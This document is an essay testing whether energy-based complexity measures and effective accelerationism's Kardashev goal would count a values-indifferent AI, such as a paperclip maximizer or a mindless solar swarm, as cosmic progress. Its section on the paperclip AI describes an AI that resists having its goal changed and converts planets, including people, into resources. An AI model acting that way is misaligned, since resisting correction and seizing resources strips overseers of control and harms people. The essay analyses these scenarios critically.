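# Would energy and complexity measures count a values-indifferent AI as cosmic progress?

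## The question and the test cases

Cosmic evolution is the study of how radiation, matter and life have changed over the roughly 14 billion years since the Big Bang, and its usual account runs from simple to complex. At first the universe held only undifferentiated energy. As it cooled, quarks formed and joined into protons and neutrons, which gathered into the nuclei of the lightest elements. Stars fused those into carbon and oxygen, and some stars produced the heavy metals when they collapsed and exploded. Planets and minerals followed, and life arose on at least one planet. Cells with nuclei appeared around two billion years ago, and animals with central nervous systems a little over half a billion years ago. People are so recent that a 14-minute film of the whole history would show them only within its last second, as the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson writes in *The Natural Science Underlying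 Big History* (2014).

Some writers who tell this story also propose a complexity measure, a rule that assigns each system a number meant to reflect how complex it is, and rank stars, plants and societies by it. A few go further and treat rising complexity as a goal, so that a future with more energy use or more intricate structure is a better one. Artificial intelligence is a hard case for that view. A capable enough AI might take planets apart and rebuild them as something else, using energy on a scale no civilization has reached, while caring about nothing that any person cares about. Would the proposed measures count that as progress? The same question arises for things with no goals, such as stars, flames and bacteria, which also use energy at high rates.

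### Three claims that travel together

This literature often combines three claims. The first is historical, that complexity has risen. The second is about measurement, that a given number, such as energy flow per gram, measures complexity. The third is about value, that more complexity is better. The third would remain an open question even if the first two were true, just as a country's population may have grown for two centuries, and its census may have counted it accurately, without this showing that the country ought to want more people.

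The historical claim has the widest support, but only as a general trend. Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, calls it seemingly indisputable that complexity generally increases with evolution, defining complexity as "intricacy, complication, variety, or involvement among the interconnected parts of a system". Individual systems can still run down. On Chaisson's account, the Sun will grow more complex for about another seven billion years and then end as a white dwarf, a cooling ball of carbon with almost no energy passing through it. Researchers also disagree about whether a law explains the trend. The mineralogist Robert Hazen and the astrobiologist Michael Wong propose one, and Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) contrasts their proposal with the view of the biologist Ernst Mayr, who thought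 the appearance of humanlike intelligence "utterly improbable".

People who agree on the trend disagree about how to measure it. Chaisson uses energy rate density, the energy that passes through a system per second per gram of its mass. Hazen and Wong use functional information, a concept from the biologist Jack Szostak. A strand of RNA that binds to a target molecule has a lot of functional information if hardly any other strands of the same length would bind to that target just as well, and little if many would. The figure therefore depends on the task, and the same strand scores differently against a different target. Hazen concedes that nobody can calculate it for most physical objects, including a living cell, but he defends it as a concept that allows approximate judgements. Sara Walker, who works on a rival measure (the fewest steps needed to make an object from its ingredients), told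 Quanta Magazine that she sees no objective way to test the proposed law. Chaisson distrusts all information-based measures, and his best evidence is that a human has about 22,300 genes and an apple about 57,000.

Chaisson says little about value. He describes systems as evolving "uncaringly", finds no evidence that humans are the culmination of anything, and says humanity cannot be certain to what end society's demand for energy is growing. By contrast, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes a thermodynamic tendency towards civilizations that capture more energy, calls it the "will of the universe", and aims to speed it up. *Notes* is an early statement of effective accelerationism, a movement begun in 2022 that wants technology and energy use to grow as fast as possible.

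The two claims need to be kept apart because a counterexample can count against either one. Suppose a measure ranks a planet-sized heap of junk above a rainforest. One might respond that the rainforest is obviously more complex, so the measure fails to track complexity. Or one might accept that the heap is more complex and conclude that complexity isn't what we care about. The cases below can raise either problem, depending on the measure.

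### Free energy, entropy and dissipative systems

Three ideas from thermodynamics recur throughout. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. A charged phone battery has plenty of it. When the battery is flat, the energy still exists as heat in the phone and the room, but it can no longer power the phone.

Entropy measures how far energy has spread out and become useless for work. The temperature difference between a cup of hot coffee and a cool room could, in principle, drive a very small engine. An hour later the coffee and the room are equally warm. The total energy is the same, but no temperature difference is left to drive the engine. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the combined entropy of a system and its surroundings does not fall, which is why the coffee never reheats itself. Chaisson notes that what counts as spent energy is partly relative. Sunlight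 is dispersed compared with the nuclear fuel in the Sun's core, but it is concentrated compared with the infrared that the Earth sends back into space, which is why plants can live on it.

A dissipative system is a structure maintained by a flow of energy, which it degrades to heat. A candle flame holds its shape for hours while the gas in it is constantly replaced, but it goes out if the wax or air is cut off. A paperclip, by contrast, can last fifty years in a drawer with nothing flowing through it. Stars, plants and people are also dissipative systems. Chaisson calls them islands of order, and they don't violate the second law of thermodynamics, because entropy increases outside them by more than it decreases inside.

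Chaisson thinks the thermodynamics of systems out of equilibrium also explains why such islands multiply, with no new science needed. Hazen and Wong, in the Nautilus interview *Time Brings Order to the Universe*, say that a law is missing, one that must agree with the second law but cannot be derived from it.

### An AI that wants paperclips

The standard illustration of an AI with worthless goals comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagines a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips because well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system. It starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It also resists any attempt to give it another goal, because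 it ranks its options by how many paperclips they lead to, and changing its goal would lead to far fewer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, argued in an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan published (2016) that the paperclip maximizer doesn't hate you. But you are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips, so leaving you alive would mean making fewer paperclips. Caplan found much of Yudkowsky's wording too full of jargon to judge, but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

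Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. This goes against many people's instinct that a mind clever enough to dismantle a planet would also see that paperclips don't matter. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. An agent could have the highest degree of that skill and still be unable to grasp moral truths, if there are any, or it could grasp them but have another desire strong enough to override them. He allows a few exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

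The thesis concerns which agents are possible, not which ones developers will build. In 2012, Bostrom guessed that an AI that counts the grains of sand on a beach, or calculates digits of pi forever, would be easier to build than one with human values. That was before developers trained large systems on human writing, and nothing below depends on his guess. *Arguing orthogonality published form*, a later defence on the forum LessWrong, argues for a narrower version in three steps. It first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. It then argues that if humans can build human-level AIs at all, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same then holds for any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly.

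Such an agent would want planets for their matter and free energy, which Bostrom argues are useful for almost any goal. Agents with very different goals therefore have the same reason to acquire these resources. Even a modest goal need not limit how much an agent uses. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to check that there were 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

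A values-indifferent AI is a capable AI whose goals include nothing that people care about for its own sake. If its goal were to compute digits of pi, for example, it might keep people alive, trade with them and behave impeccably, but it would stop if doing something else would produce more digits.

### Four cases and a comparison

The inert tiling is the end state of the paperclip story. The AI has turned all the matter in its reach, including its own machinery, into identical, inactive paperclips stacked in regular rows. Bostrom's AI fills space with factories, which have energy pouring through them while they work, but this test case is the finished stack. The clips need no flow of energy to persist, although any in sunlight will warm up and radiate the heat away again. A complete description of the stack is also short, because it needs only one clip, the spacing and the number of clips.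 If the AI converted only Mercury into one-gram clips, that number would be about 3 × 10²⁶.

The silent swarm can borrow from a detailed engineering proposal. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask what it would take to send probes to every reachable galaxy, and their plan begins with taking Mercury apart. They would turn half of the planet's 3.3 × 10²³ kg into thin mirrors, at 3.9 kg per square metre, circling the Sun at about Mercury's present distance. The mirrors would concentrate sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells, and they expect to capture about a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ W in usable form. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface and use each batch of collectors to power the mining for the next. On their assumptions the planet is gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*,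 an essay on Substack, sets out to criticise that plan, but a slower schedule would produce the same finished object.

The silent swarm is this structure with computers in place of the probe launchers. For scoring, its mass is that of Mercury and its energy supply is the Sun's entire output, or a third of that if only usable power counts. The computers do whatever serves the AI's goal, and by stipulation neither the swarm nor any program running on it has any experience. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an effective accelerationist text, includes the claim that "zombie" intelligences, which are clever but have no experience, would lose out to conscious ones. The stipulation stands because a measure should be able to score a swarm without experience even if no such swarm would survive for long.

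The useless computation case concerns what a memory contains. The AI runs very long calculations, chosen because they have no shortcut, and stores the results. Nobody else wants these results, and the AI wants them only as things to have calculated. Its motive is modeled on that of Bostrom's pi calculator. For the memory, Armstrong and Sandberg describe a diamond in which two kinds of carbon atom serve as ones and zeros. A gram would hold 5 × 10²² bits, about twenty times their figure for all the data in the human world, and would keep them without power. The case matters most for logical depth, which scores a string by how long its shortest or nearly shortest program takes to produce it.

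The natural dissipators, which involve no AI, are the Sun (the same 3.8 × 10²⁶ W, with a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kg), a candle flame, a hurricane, and a fast-growing bacterium such as *E. coli* (around 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ kg). All four are dissipative systems, assumed here not to be conscious, and they serve as a control. If a measure rates a bacterium above a person, then its high score for a mindless swarm has a more ordinary cause than the strangeness of superintelligence. People who build these measures already worry about this. Wong told Quanta Magazine that he wanted an account of life abstract enough to cover unfamiliar chemistry without also including self-organizing structures like hurricanes.

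These scores mean little without a baseline, and the natural choice is the human brain and humanity as a whole, where nearly everyone agrees that something of value is going on. An adult human brain weighs about 1.3 kg and runs on about 20 W. For humanity, Chaisson counts nearly seven billion people using 18 terawatts (1.8 × 10¹³ W). He includes the mass of their bodies, at 50 kg each, but not their buildings and machines, for a total of 3.5 × 10¹¹ kg. The population has since passed eight billion, but the ratio of power to mass has not changed enough to affect any comparison with a planet or a star.

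Three questions apply to each measure and each case. The first is whether the measure scores the case highly, which is often a matter of arithmetic once one has settled whose mass and energy to count. The second is whether the measure's proponents would accept the result. Someone who offers a number purely as a description of nature can accept an odd ranking more easily than someone who wants to maximise that number. The third is whether the score would rise and fall with what makes a world good or bad, or has only happened to rise alongside things worth caring about on Earth so far.

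## Energy flow as the measure of cosmic evolution

Chaisson presented his measure, energy rate density, in the book *Cosmic Evolution* (2001) and developed it in papers published between 2010 and 2015. It is the power flowing through a system divided by the system's mass. In *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* (2015), Chaisson counts only free energy, meaning energy available for work.

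The Sun gives off about 4 × 10³³ erg per second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ g, so its energy rate density is 2 erg/s/g, or 0.0002 W/kg. A human brain runs on about 20 W, which is 143,000 erg/s/g (14 W/kg) for a 1.4 kg brain and 154,000 erg/s/g for a 1.3 kg brain. Chaisson's figure is 150,000. Per gram, the brain handles about 75,000 times as much power as the Sun, which is bright only because it is so big. For the whole body, Chaisson assumes a 65 kg person who eats 2,800 kcal a day, which gives about 20,000 erg/s/g, or 2 W/kg.

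He divides by mass because ranking things by total energy gives an order he thinks is plainly wrong. A star releases far more energy than a flower, yet he takes it as obvious that any living thing is more complicated than any lifeless one. Dividing by mass ranks the flower higher. So he chose the formula partly because it agreed with an informal judgement he already held about what is complex. This is a normal way to build a measure. Early thermometers had to agree roughly with people's sense of hot and cold before anyone would trust them over that sense. But it means that agreement with intuition in familiar cases is weak evidence for the formula, so unfamiliar cases matter more.

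Dissipative systems depend on a supply of energy. A star without fusion collapses, and a person who stops eating dies. Chaisson hypothesises that more intricate structures need a larger energy flow per gram to build or maintain them. If so, one can estimate a thing's complexity from its power and mass without describing its structure. A reviewer of his 2001 book in American Scientist praised the measure because scientists can apply it to real systems, but found the link from energy flow to complexity "somewhat problematic". One difficulty is that energy can pass through a thing without organising much, as in an electric kettle.

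### From galaxies to societies

Chaisson's main series runs as follows.

| System | When it arose | erg/s/g | W/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 12 billion years ago | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Sun | 5 billion years ago | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Plants, on average | 3 billion years ago | 900 | 0.09 |
| Animals, on average | 0.5 billion years ago | 40,000 | 4 |
| Human brain | about 300,000 years ago | 150,000 | 15 |
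| Human society | today | 500,000 | 50 |

Every row except the brain comes from a table in Chaisson's *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*. The brain's value comes from his 2001 book, and its date is the one he gives for early hunter-gatherers. The date for plants matches the age of the rocks with the earliest possible traces of chlorophyll. Land plants are younger, at less than half a billion years old. In *Energy Rate Density. II. Probing Further a New Complexity Metric* (2011), Chaisson extended the analysis to more systems and judged that the results strengthened his case.

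The figure for the Milky Way is the least settled. *Using Complexity Science to Search for Unity in the Natural Sciences* (Chaisson 2012) gives about 0.1 erg/s/g rather than 0.5. The value in the 2015 paper converts to 10 erg/s/g, five times the Sun's, which is probably a unit error.

His calculation for the average plant is an example. Plants take in about 17 kJ of sunlight for each gram of new growth and grow about 200 billion tonnes a year, so they take in roughly 10¹⁴ W. Dividing that by the 1.2 trillion tonnes of living plants gives 0.09 W/kg, or 900 erg/s/g.

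His finer comparisons are less reliable. He lists evergreen trees at 5,500, deciduous trees at 7,200, wheat at 13,500 and maize at 22,500, and presents the increase as evidence that energy flow rises with botanical complexity. But he also says that forests make up about 90% of the world's plant mass. If that is right and the average for all plants is 900, forests can't average more than about 1,000. The mismatch arises because he scaled the 900 figure by how efficiently each kind of plant converts sunlight, instead of dividing each plant's power by its mass, so the list ranks plants by efficiency.

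The Sun and the average plant differ by a factor of 450, too much for errors of this size to reverse their order. A brain and a society differ by a factor of just three, and society ranks higher only if its mass excludes buildings and machines. If each person's share of the buildings and vehicles weighed four times as much as the person, society's value would fall to 100,000, below the brain's. A single car weighs far more than that. Chaisson excludes buildings and machines because he is interested in the energy flowing through the human group.

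He also follows single systems through time. The newborn Sun's energy flow was about 1 erg/s/g. It will reach 4 as the Sun begins to swell, 120 when it is a red giant and about 2,000 shortly before fusion stops. The remaining white dwarf will have about 0.002. The rise matches a real change in structure, because an old star has layers of different elements while a young one is mostly uniform hydrogen. But the dying Sun will also briefly score higher than the average plant, contrary to the judgement that led him to divide by mass.

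The increase is steepest in human groups. He estimates that hunter-gatherers used 40,000 erg/s/g, early farmers used 100,000, and people in the most energy-intensive countries now use about 2 million. Population growth doesn't explain the increase, because the figures are per unit of body mass.

### Why energy and not information

Chaisson's case for energy is mostly practical. Energy has one definition in physics and explicit units, and scientists can calculate its flow through a galaxy and a goldfish in the same way. He finds information and entropy abstract, hard to define to everyone's satisfaction and even harder to measure. Biologists don't agree on how to measure complexity. Some use genome size, while others count cell types or look at body form and behavioural flexibility.

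Chaisson's evidence against genome size is good. A human has 3.2 billion base pairs, wheat has about 17 billion, and a lungfish about 133 billion. But genome length is one of the crudest information measures, and its failure tells us little about measures of what a sequence does or how long it took to compute. Chaisson also suspects that information is a kind of energy, but says he cannot prove it. He grants that there may be better measures for stars alone or for animals alone, but claims that no other single number covers them all.

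Chaisson's definition of complexity is problematic. His 2015 paper still describes complexity as intricacy, but adds a working definition of it as either the information needed to describe a system or the rate of energy flow through a given mass. If complexity just means energy flow per gram, the two rise together by definition. If it means intricacy, someone has to judge intricacy separately and check whether the energy figures match. Chaisson's check is largely a ranking that most readers would accept anyway, with animals above plants, mammals above reptiles and brains above bodies.

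Like Chaisson, historians found the measure useful because it connects stars with cities. They needed such a connection for Big History, the field that tells human history as part of the history of the universe. P2P Foundation's *Power Density*, an account of Big History, adopts the view that more complex structures can arise only when energy flows through matter, and takes the correlation between complexity and energy rate density from Chaisson. It also cautions that energy flow is less straightforward than it looks. The historian Fred Spier wrote a 2005 article on energy flows and the rise and demise of complexity, and a 2010 book on Big History. Chaisson recommends both and thanks Spier for comments on his own work, but in 2015 he cited the book when complaining of the "misconception" that energy is poorly defined.

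Technology writers also took up the measure. On his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly reproduces a table from the 2001 book and focuses on its top rows, where jet fighters and computer chips score far higher than the human brain.

### Selection and the optimal range

Chaisson goes further and proposes that energy flow helps determine which systems last. As the flow through a system changes, the system reaches critical points where it may shift into a new, more intricate steady state that can use the larger flow. Chance affects which shifts become possible, and selection then removes the systems that can't handle their energy flow. Too little energy fails to sustain a system, and too much destroys it. The optimal range between these extremes differs by kind of system. Stars and galaxies mostly lie between 0.01 and 100 erg/s/g, plants and animals between 1,000 and 100,000, and societies and machines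 above that.

Chaisson finds no sign in his data that evolution maximises or minimises energy flow, whereas Alfred Lotka suggested in the 1920s that biological evolution maximises the total flow of energy through living things. More flow helps a system only up to a point. Chaisson also calls the control of energy flow necessary for growing complexity but not necessarily sufficient, since a plant needs water and carbon dioxide as well as light.

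Some of his examples fit well. Flowering plants grow faster than conifers and their relatives, and their leaves rot quickly, enriching the soil for more flowering plants. They spread rapidly from about 125 million years ago and now account for almost nine in ten land plants. Among machines, steamships replaced sailing clippers, and engines replaced horses on most farms. But energy per gram needn't have been the cause. Shipowners wanted shorter journeys and heavier loads, and more power was a way to get them.

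Stars fit less well. A star of ten solar masses has an energy rate density of about 600 while it fuses hydrogen and 4,000 by the time it fuses oxygen. Then, on Chaisson's account, it exceeds its optimum and explodes, after about 50 million years. The Sun will last around 12 billion years, but he describes it as the one that selection removes, because it will never get hot enough to fuse carbon and become more complex. So "selected" here can't mean "lasted longer". His reason is that exploding stars scatter the heavy elements from which richer stars later form. Even so, he attributes the Sun's end to too little energy flow and the larger star's to too much, already knowing how each star ends. A proper test would need the limits in advance, just as gardeners can use known limits for temperature and water to predict which plants will die. Chaisson says that the role of energy rate density in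 the evolution of particular lineages "remains broad and general, not specific and detailed".

### Purpose, progress and value

Chaisson draws cosmic history as an arrow from the Big Bang to the present, but says that no "purpose, plan or design" is evident in the data behind it. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, adds that the arrow isn't pointing at us and "points toward nothing in particular, just the future generally". The human body's score on his measure is typical of mammals, and birds in flight score several times higher. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, Chaisson (2014) calls human beings and their inventions "not special, unique, or apart" from nature.

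He does use the word "progress" in his paper on energy as an evolutionary driver, which describes social progress, "unapologetically", in terms of energy consumption. But when he says technology has made life better, he appeals to health, education and welfare, which he wouldn't need to do if energy per gram were already his standard for a good life. He also takes environmental damage into account.

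Chaisson's practical advice also values energy for what it does for people. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), he calculates the effect of non-renewable energy use growing by 2% a year. After about eight doublings, or 280 years, the waste heat would warm the Earth by 3°C, even if nobody released any more greenhouse gas. He recommends switching to solar power, which uses energy that would have warmed the planet anyway, so that energy use per person could keep rising without overheating it. He thinks this rise may be necessary for the species to survive, and he credits energy with much of our "health, wealth, and security".

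Chaisson is most enthusiastic in a course text, *Future Evolution* (2013), which says that technological civilisations may be opening a "Life Era", in which life begins to control matter as matter once came to dominate radiation. He welcomes this as a chance for advanced life to understand the universe and its own place in it. But his threshold is the ability to manipulate matter and genes, whatever the purpose. A values-indifferent AI that took Mercury apart would manipulate matter on a larger scale than any human society has.

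### Machines that outscore their makers

By Chaisson's figures, the room-sized ENIAC computer of the 1940s had an energy rate density of 64,000 erg/s/g, and a MacBook laptop that draws 60 W and weighs 2.2 kg has about 280,000, nearly twice the brain's. He says he has "no qualms" about machines scoring this high, since people build them. The 2013 course text qualifies that reason with "at least for now".

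He separates complexity from intelligence. A high score doesn't make a device smarter than a person, although he thinks it arguably makes some devices more complex, given how fast they process data and use energy. The caption to his graph of people and machines describes energy rate density as a proposed measure of complexity, "not necessarily of intelligence".

The columnist Chet Raymo, discussing the 2001 book in Science Musings (2000), wrote that computer chips are less sentient than human brains but, by Chaisson's definition, more complex. Raymo's reading fits the formula, which contains only power and mass. Chaisson calls people "sentient" and "conscious" in passing, but neither property enters the calculation. On this view, the silent swarm could, without paradox, have a high energy rate density and no experience, just as a laptop does.

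In his 2012 chapter on singularities, he calls it inevitable, "indeed quite ordinary", that new forms of complexity will supplant humanity as the most complex system known, as people once took precedence over plants and reptiles. He thinks the next leap will probably matter no more than earlier ones, such as the origin of life. In a 2014 paper he softened this to "perhaps eventually supplanting". He prefers an outcome in which people and machines coexist, and supports that hope with past cases such as plants and animals adapting to each other's benefit. But in the same paper he notes that most complex systems have gone extinct, and asks whether humankind might too if it loses control to machines.

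That paper also contains the nearest thing to a value judgement drawn from the curve itself. He notes that some people wonder whether we should preserve our essential humanity and halt the growth of machines. He answers that "we should not, indeed could not", given the natural rise in energy rate density.

The "could not" is a forecast, which is hard to reconcile with his view that evolution is unpredictable and with his evidence that the rise has already levelled off for engines and aircraft. The "should not" doesn't follow from the rise. Waste heat is just as natural a result of growing energy use, yet he urges people to change course on it.

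## Energy growth as the goal: effective accelerationism

Chaisson moves from a natural trend to advice about machines in one sentence, and effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is founded on the same move. Its two founders, writing anonymously as Beff Jezos and bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. In late 2023, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum machine learning at Google and then founded Extropic, which designs AI hardware based on thermodynamics. Verdon has since explained e/acc under his own name, at greatest length in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (December 2023) and in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (2026), an interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu.

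### From heat to markets

The argument starts from dissipative adaptation, Jeremy England's proposal that matter driven by an outside energy source tends, under certain conditions, towards states that absorb and dissipate more work. The founders leave out those conditions when they write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. On the podcast, Verdon compared a person with a rock of similar mass. The person eats, uses electricity and gives off far more heat, so Verdon regards life as a faster way of using up free energy.

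The founders then treat the rest of history as the same process. They argue that living things replicate because more copies use up free energy faster, which makes evolution a special case of the principle. In their view, intelligence is faster adaptation. A plant lineage may need thousands of generations to adjust to a drier climate, but an animal that recognises patterns can find the remaining water in an afternoon. They describe firms and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, which markets direct to those useful to civilisation. The founders therefore call capitalism a form of intelligence, a view they also find in the philosopher Nick Land.

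E/acc aims to speed this process up by leaving markets to discover what new technology is good for and resisting heavy regulation, especially of AI. In support, the founders cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they summarise as saying that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. If all the members are equally fit, selection can't raise the average. So the founders want as much variety as possible among firms, cultures and technologies. They think regulators suppress this variety while relying on models far simpler than the economy they are trying to steer.

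Fisher's theorem is about fitness, which means success in leaving descendants, and the fittest organism isn't always the one that uses the most energy. Fish in dark caves have lost their eyes, which use a lot of energy. So even if variety does help a population adapt, adaptation can lower its energy use.

The argument so far describes what tends to happen. On the podcast, Verdon said the core thesis of e/acc is that this process "is good and we should keep it going". One of his reasons is that people have little choice, since thermodynamics, like gravity, applies whether they like it or not. Another is self-interest, because he expects groups that embrace technology to outlast those that don't. In the 2026 interview he sums this up as "accelerate or die". His moral reason is that living matter is rare and precious, so people have a responsibility to spread it, partly for the sake of the future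 people a larger civilisation could support.

The appeal to inevitability is the weakest, because an inevitable outcome doesn't need a movement to bring it about. Verdon answers that the physics gives only a statistical tendency and that people's expectations affect what happens, so pessimism can bring about the decline it predicts. But if people can affect the direction, they need a reason to prefer one direction over another. A reader made a similar point under the 2022 post, imagining a doctor who leaves a cancer untreated because the patient's death would return nutrients to the ecosystem. The self-interested reason also claims too much, since an adult elephant may live for decades after it stops growing. The moral reason is better, but it rests on the value of life and consciousness, with energy as the means of sustaining them.

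### The Kardashev scale

The movement measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the total power they use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed three types in 1964. On Verdon's description, a Type I civilisation uses as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, a Type II civilisation uses the Sun's entire output, and a Type III civilisation does the same for a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale:

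K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is power in watts. Chaisson's figure for humanity, 1.8 × 10¹³ W, has a base-10 logarithm of 13.26, so K is about 0.73. The formula puts Type I at 10¹⁶ W, Type II at 10²⁶ W and Type III at 10³⁶ W, which are round numbers. The sunlight reaching the Earth is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W, so a civilisation that met Verdon's description of Type I would score 1.12.

The scale is logarithmic, so a rise of 0.01 means about 26% more power, and humanity would need around 550 times its present power to reach 1. At 2% growth a year, that would take roughly 320 years. Chaisson's limit from waste heat would come some 40 years earlier, unless the energy came from sunlight. The founders expect civilisation to expand beyond the Earth and the solar system, since "most free energy lies outwards". In 2026, Verdon talked of moving much of our computing to a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar-powered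 satellites around the Sun. The silent swarm is a structure of this kind and would score just above 2.

Unlike Chaisson's measure, the Kardashev scale doesn't divide by mass, but neither measure depends on what the power is used for. Verdon advises young people to follow the "Kardashev gradient", meaning to choose whatever work would do most to move civilisation up the scale, and cites his own switch from quantum computing to energy-efficient AI hardware as an example. But a chip that does the same work on a tenth of the power lowers K at first. It raises K only if people use the savings for more computing, or if the extra computing helps them find more energy. Both are plausible, but Verdon seems to treat K as a sign of what a civilisation can do rather than as a number to raise by any available means.

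### Happiness as the rival target

The name "effective accelerationism" plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. Verdon describes effective altruists as maximising "hedons", units of pleasure, with suffering counted as negative. At most some of them do this, and in 2026 he said he didn't know whether they all held this view. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that both movements want to do good but differ over the "loss function", the quantity an optimiser tries to minimise.

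He objects to happiness as a target mainly because it invites wireheading, the direct stimulation of one's own pleasure. Someone who has the right brain implant or scrolls through TikTok forever may feel good for a while, but stops doing anything productive and eventually decays. He also thinks that maximising happiness leads people to worry about the pain of farmed shrimp, which he regards as a distraction. He rejects money as a measure because the value of a currency changes, whereas he says physical energy is an objective quantity that "cannot be gamed".

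On Manifold in 2026, he described pleasure and pain as the body's rough estimate of its chances of persisting. In his account, pain warns of injury, and a break-up hurts because it lowers the odds of passing on one's genes or ideas. He would rather aim at persistence directly than at a biased estimate of it. He also said that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics.

People can game a measure by falsifying the reading or by raising the number without producing what it was meant to track. Energy has an advantage against the first method, because power readings are much harder to fake than reports of happiness. Wireheading is an example of the second. The wirehead's pleasure is real, but Verdon objects that it is no longer tied to survival and achievement. Energy has the same weakness. A government could raise K without falsifying any readings by covering a desert with electric heaters.

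Verdon's fuller definitions exclude the heaters, because heaters in an empty desert sustain nothing. The founders wrote in 2022 of converting free energy "to utility", and in 2026 he described the scale as measuring the free energy that civilisation captures and uses for its sustenance and growth. But a meter can't show which watts sustain a civilisation, so someone has to judge, and energy then loses some of the objectivity that was supposed to set it apart from happiness. That judgement is harder when no people are involved. A network of factories that makes paperclips, repairs itself and builds more factories is using energy for its own sustenance and growth, but the two sides would disagree about whether it counts as a civilisation.

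In the 2026 interview, Hsu imagined aliens visiting our part of the galaxy and looking for anything beyond natural processes such as an asteroid in its orbit or sunlight warming a planet. They would notice processes that harness a lot of energy and do "non-trivial things", and they would be more impressed if we were capturing half of the Sun's output than if we had only a few cities and satellites. Hsu asked whether this fairly described what e/acc wants, and Verdon said "totally". This test excludes asteroids, but it would count an AI that took Mercury apart to build computers that benefit nobody, because that is very non-trivial engineering.

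Verdon has recently emphasised persistence. He says that he is trying to maximise civilisation's "coherence time", roughly how long it can maintain itself, and that whatever maximises its persistence also maximises the free energy it acquires. But a civilisation that used its fuel slowly might outlast one that used it as fast as possible, and a paperclip persists with no energy flow at all.

Verdon is working on papers with researchers from the circle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which may make the connection more precise. Friston's "free energy" is a statistical measure of how badly an organism's internal model fits what it senses, not the free energy in a battery. On his theory, organisms act to keep it low. Verdon links the two by arguing that better predictors find more resources. That is often true, but an organism can also make its world predictable by staying somewhere quiet.

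### Consciousness and machine successors

The founders claim that consciousness arises naturally once intelligence passes some threshold of scale and complexity, and they call this a "phase transition". Water, for example, gets steadily hotter and then turns to steam at 100°C. On this view, making machines conscious takes only more scale and optimisation. The founders don't say where the threshold is or how to tell whether a system has crossed it.

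They also say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so it doesn't matter to them whether a mind runs on cells or silicon. This is how they distinguish themselves from transhumanists, who want to improve human beings through technology. They compare treating the human form as the only moral path to believing that the Earth is the centre of the universe. Verdon and some others in the movement call themselves post-humanists and expect minds to need non-biological hardware to reach the stars.

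They write that there is "no need to worry" about creating "zombie" intelligences, because systems without experience would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage.

Given these claims, the founders can welcome machine successors and accept the end of biological humanity while expecting the universe to contain more consciousness as a result. If the substrate doesn't matter, the disappearance of the human body isn't a loss in itself. If consciousness comes with scale, machines capable enough to replace us will have it. And if some capable machines turn out to have no experience, conscious rivals will displace them.

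The energy measure does not rule out a mindless successor. Two swarms around the Sun, one full of experience and one with none, could use the same power and so have the same K. The founders rule out the second by predicting that it won't last. They also seem to care whether the prediction is right, since telling readers not to worry about zombies makes little sense unless a zombie future would be bad. On the podcast, Verdon spoke of appreciating "the preciousness of consciousness in our universe". Consciousness is therefore a second value alongside energy, and the founders' forecast keeps the two from conflicting.

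If the forecast is wrong, they have to choose between the two values, and Verdon has made statements that support each. On the podcast he said that things would converge on whatever configuration of matter leads to maximal growth, and that people can either join in or get left behind. In 2026, he called for a morality that doesn't depend on substrate and predicted a serious debate about whether machines are conscious, which suggests that the answer matters to him. But he sets suffering aside because it is hard to find in the equations of physics, and consciousness is no easier to find there, so it's hard to see how he can dismiss suffering and still care about consciousness.

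He could avoid this by using "conscious" to mean something like "highly capable and self-modelling", which might be measurable. The founders' phrase "conscious/higher-level forms of intelligence" allows that reading. But the zombie claim would then be close to trivial, since it would mean that more capable systems beat less capable ones, and it would no longer reassure anyone worried about experience.

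The founders predict that conscious machines will outcompete unconscious ones, but they offer no evidence that experience itself gives an advantage. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with Verdon's scepticism about other people's forecasts. He refuses to estimate the probability that AI kills most people, because civilisation is a chaotic system in which small uncertainties grow quickly, yet the prediction about conscious machines concerns the same system further into the future.

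Verdon doesn't hope for human extinction. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people augment themselves with AI and live alongside AIs that have no biological component. Fridman raised the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could lead to our extinction. Verdon replied that people do the selecting, because companies run the AIs that customers find useful, much as people turned wolves into dogs. This is a reasonable point while human customers hold the money. But Hendrycks is worried about a time when AI systems may not need humans, which the comparison with dogs doesn't address.

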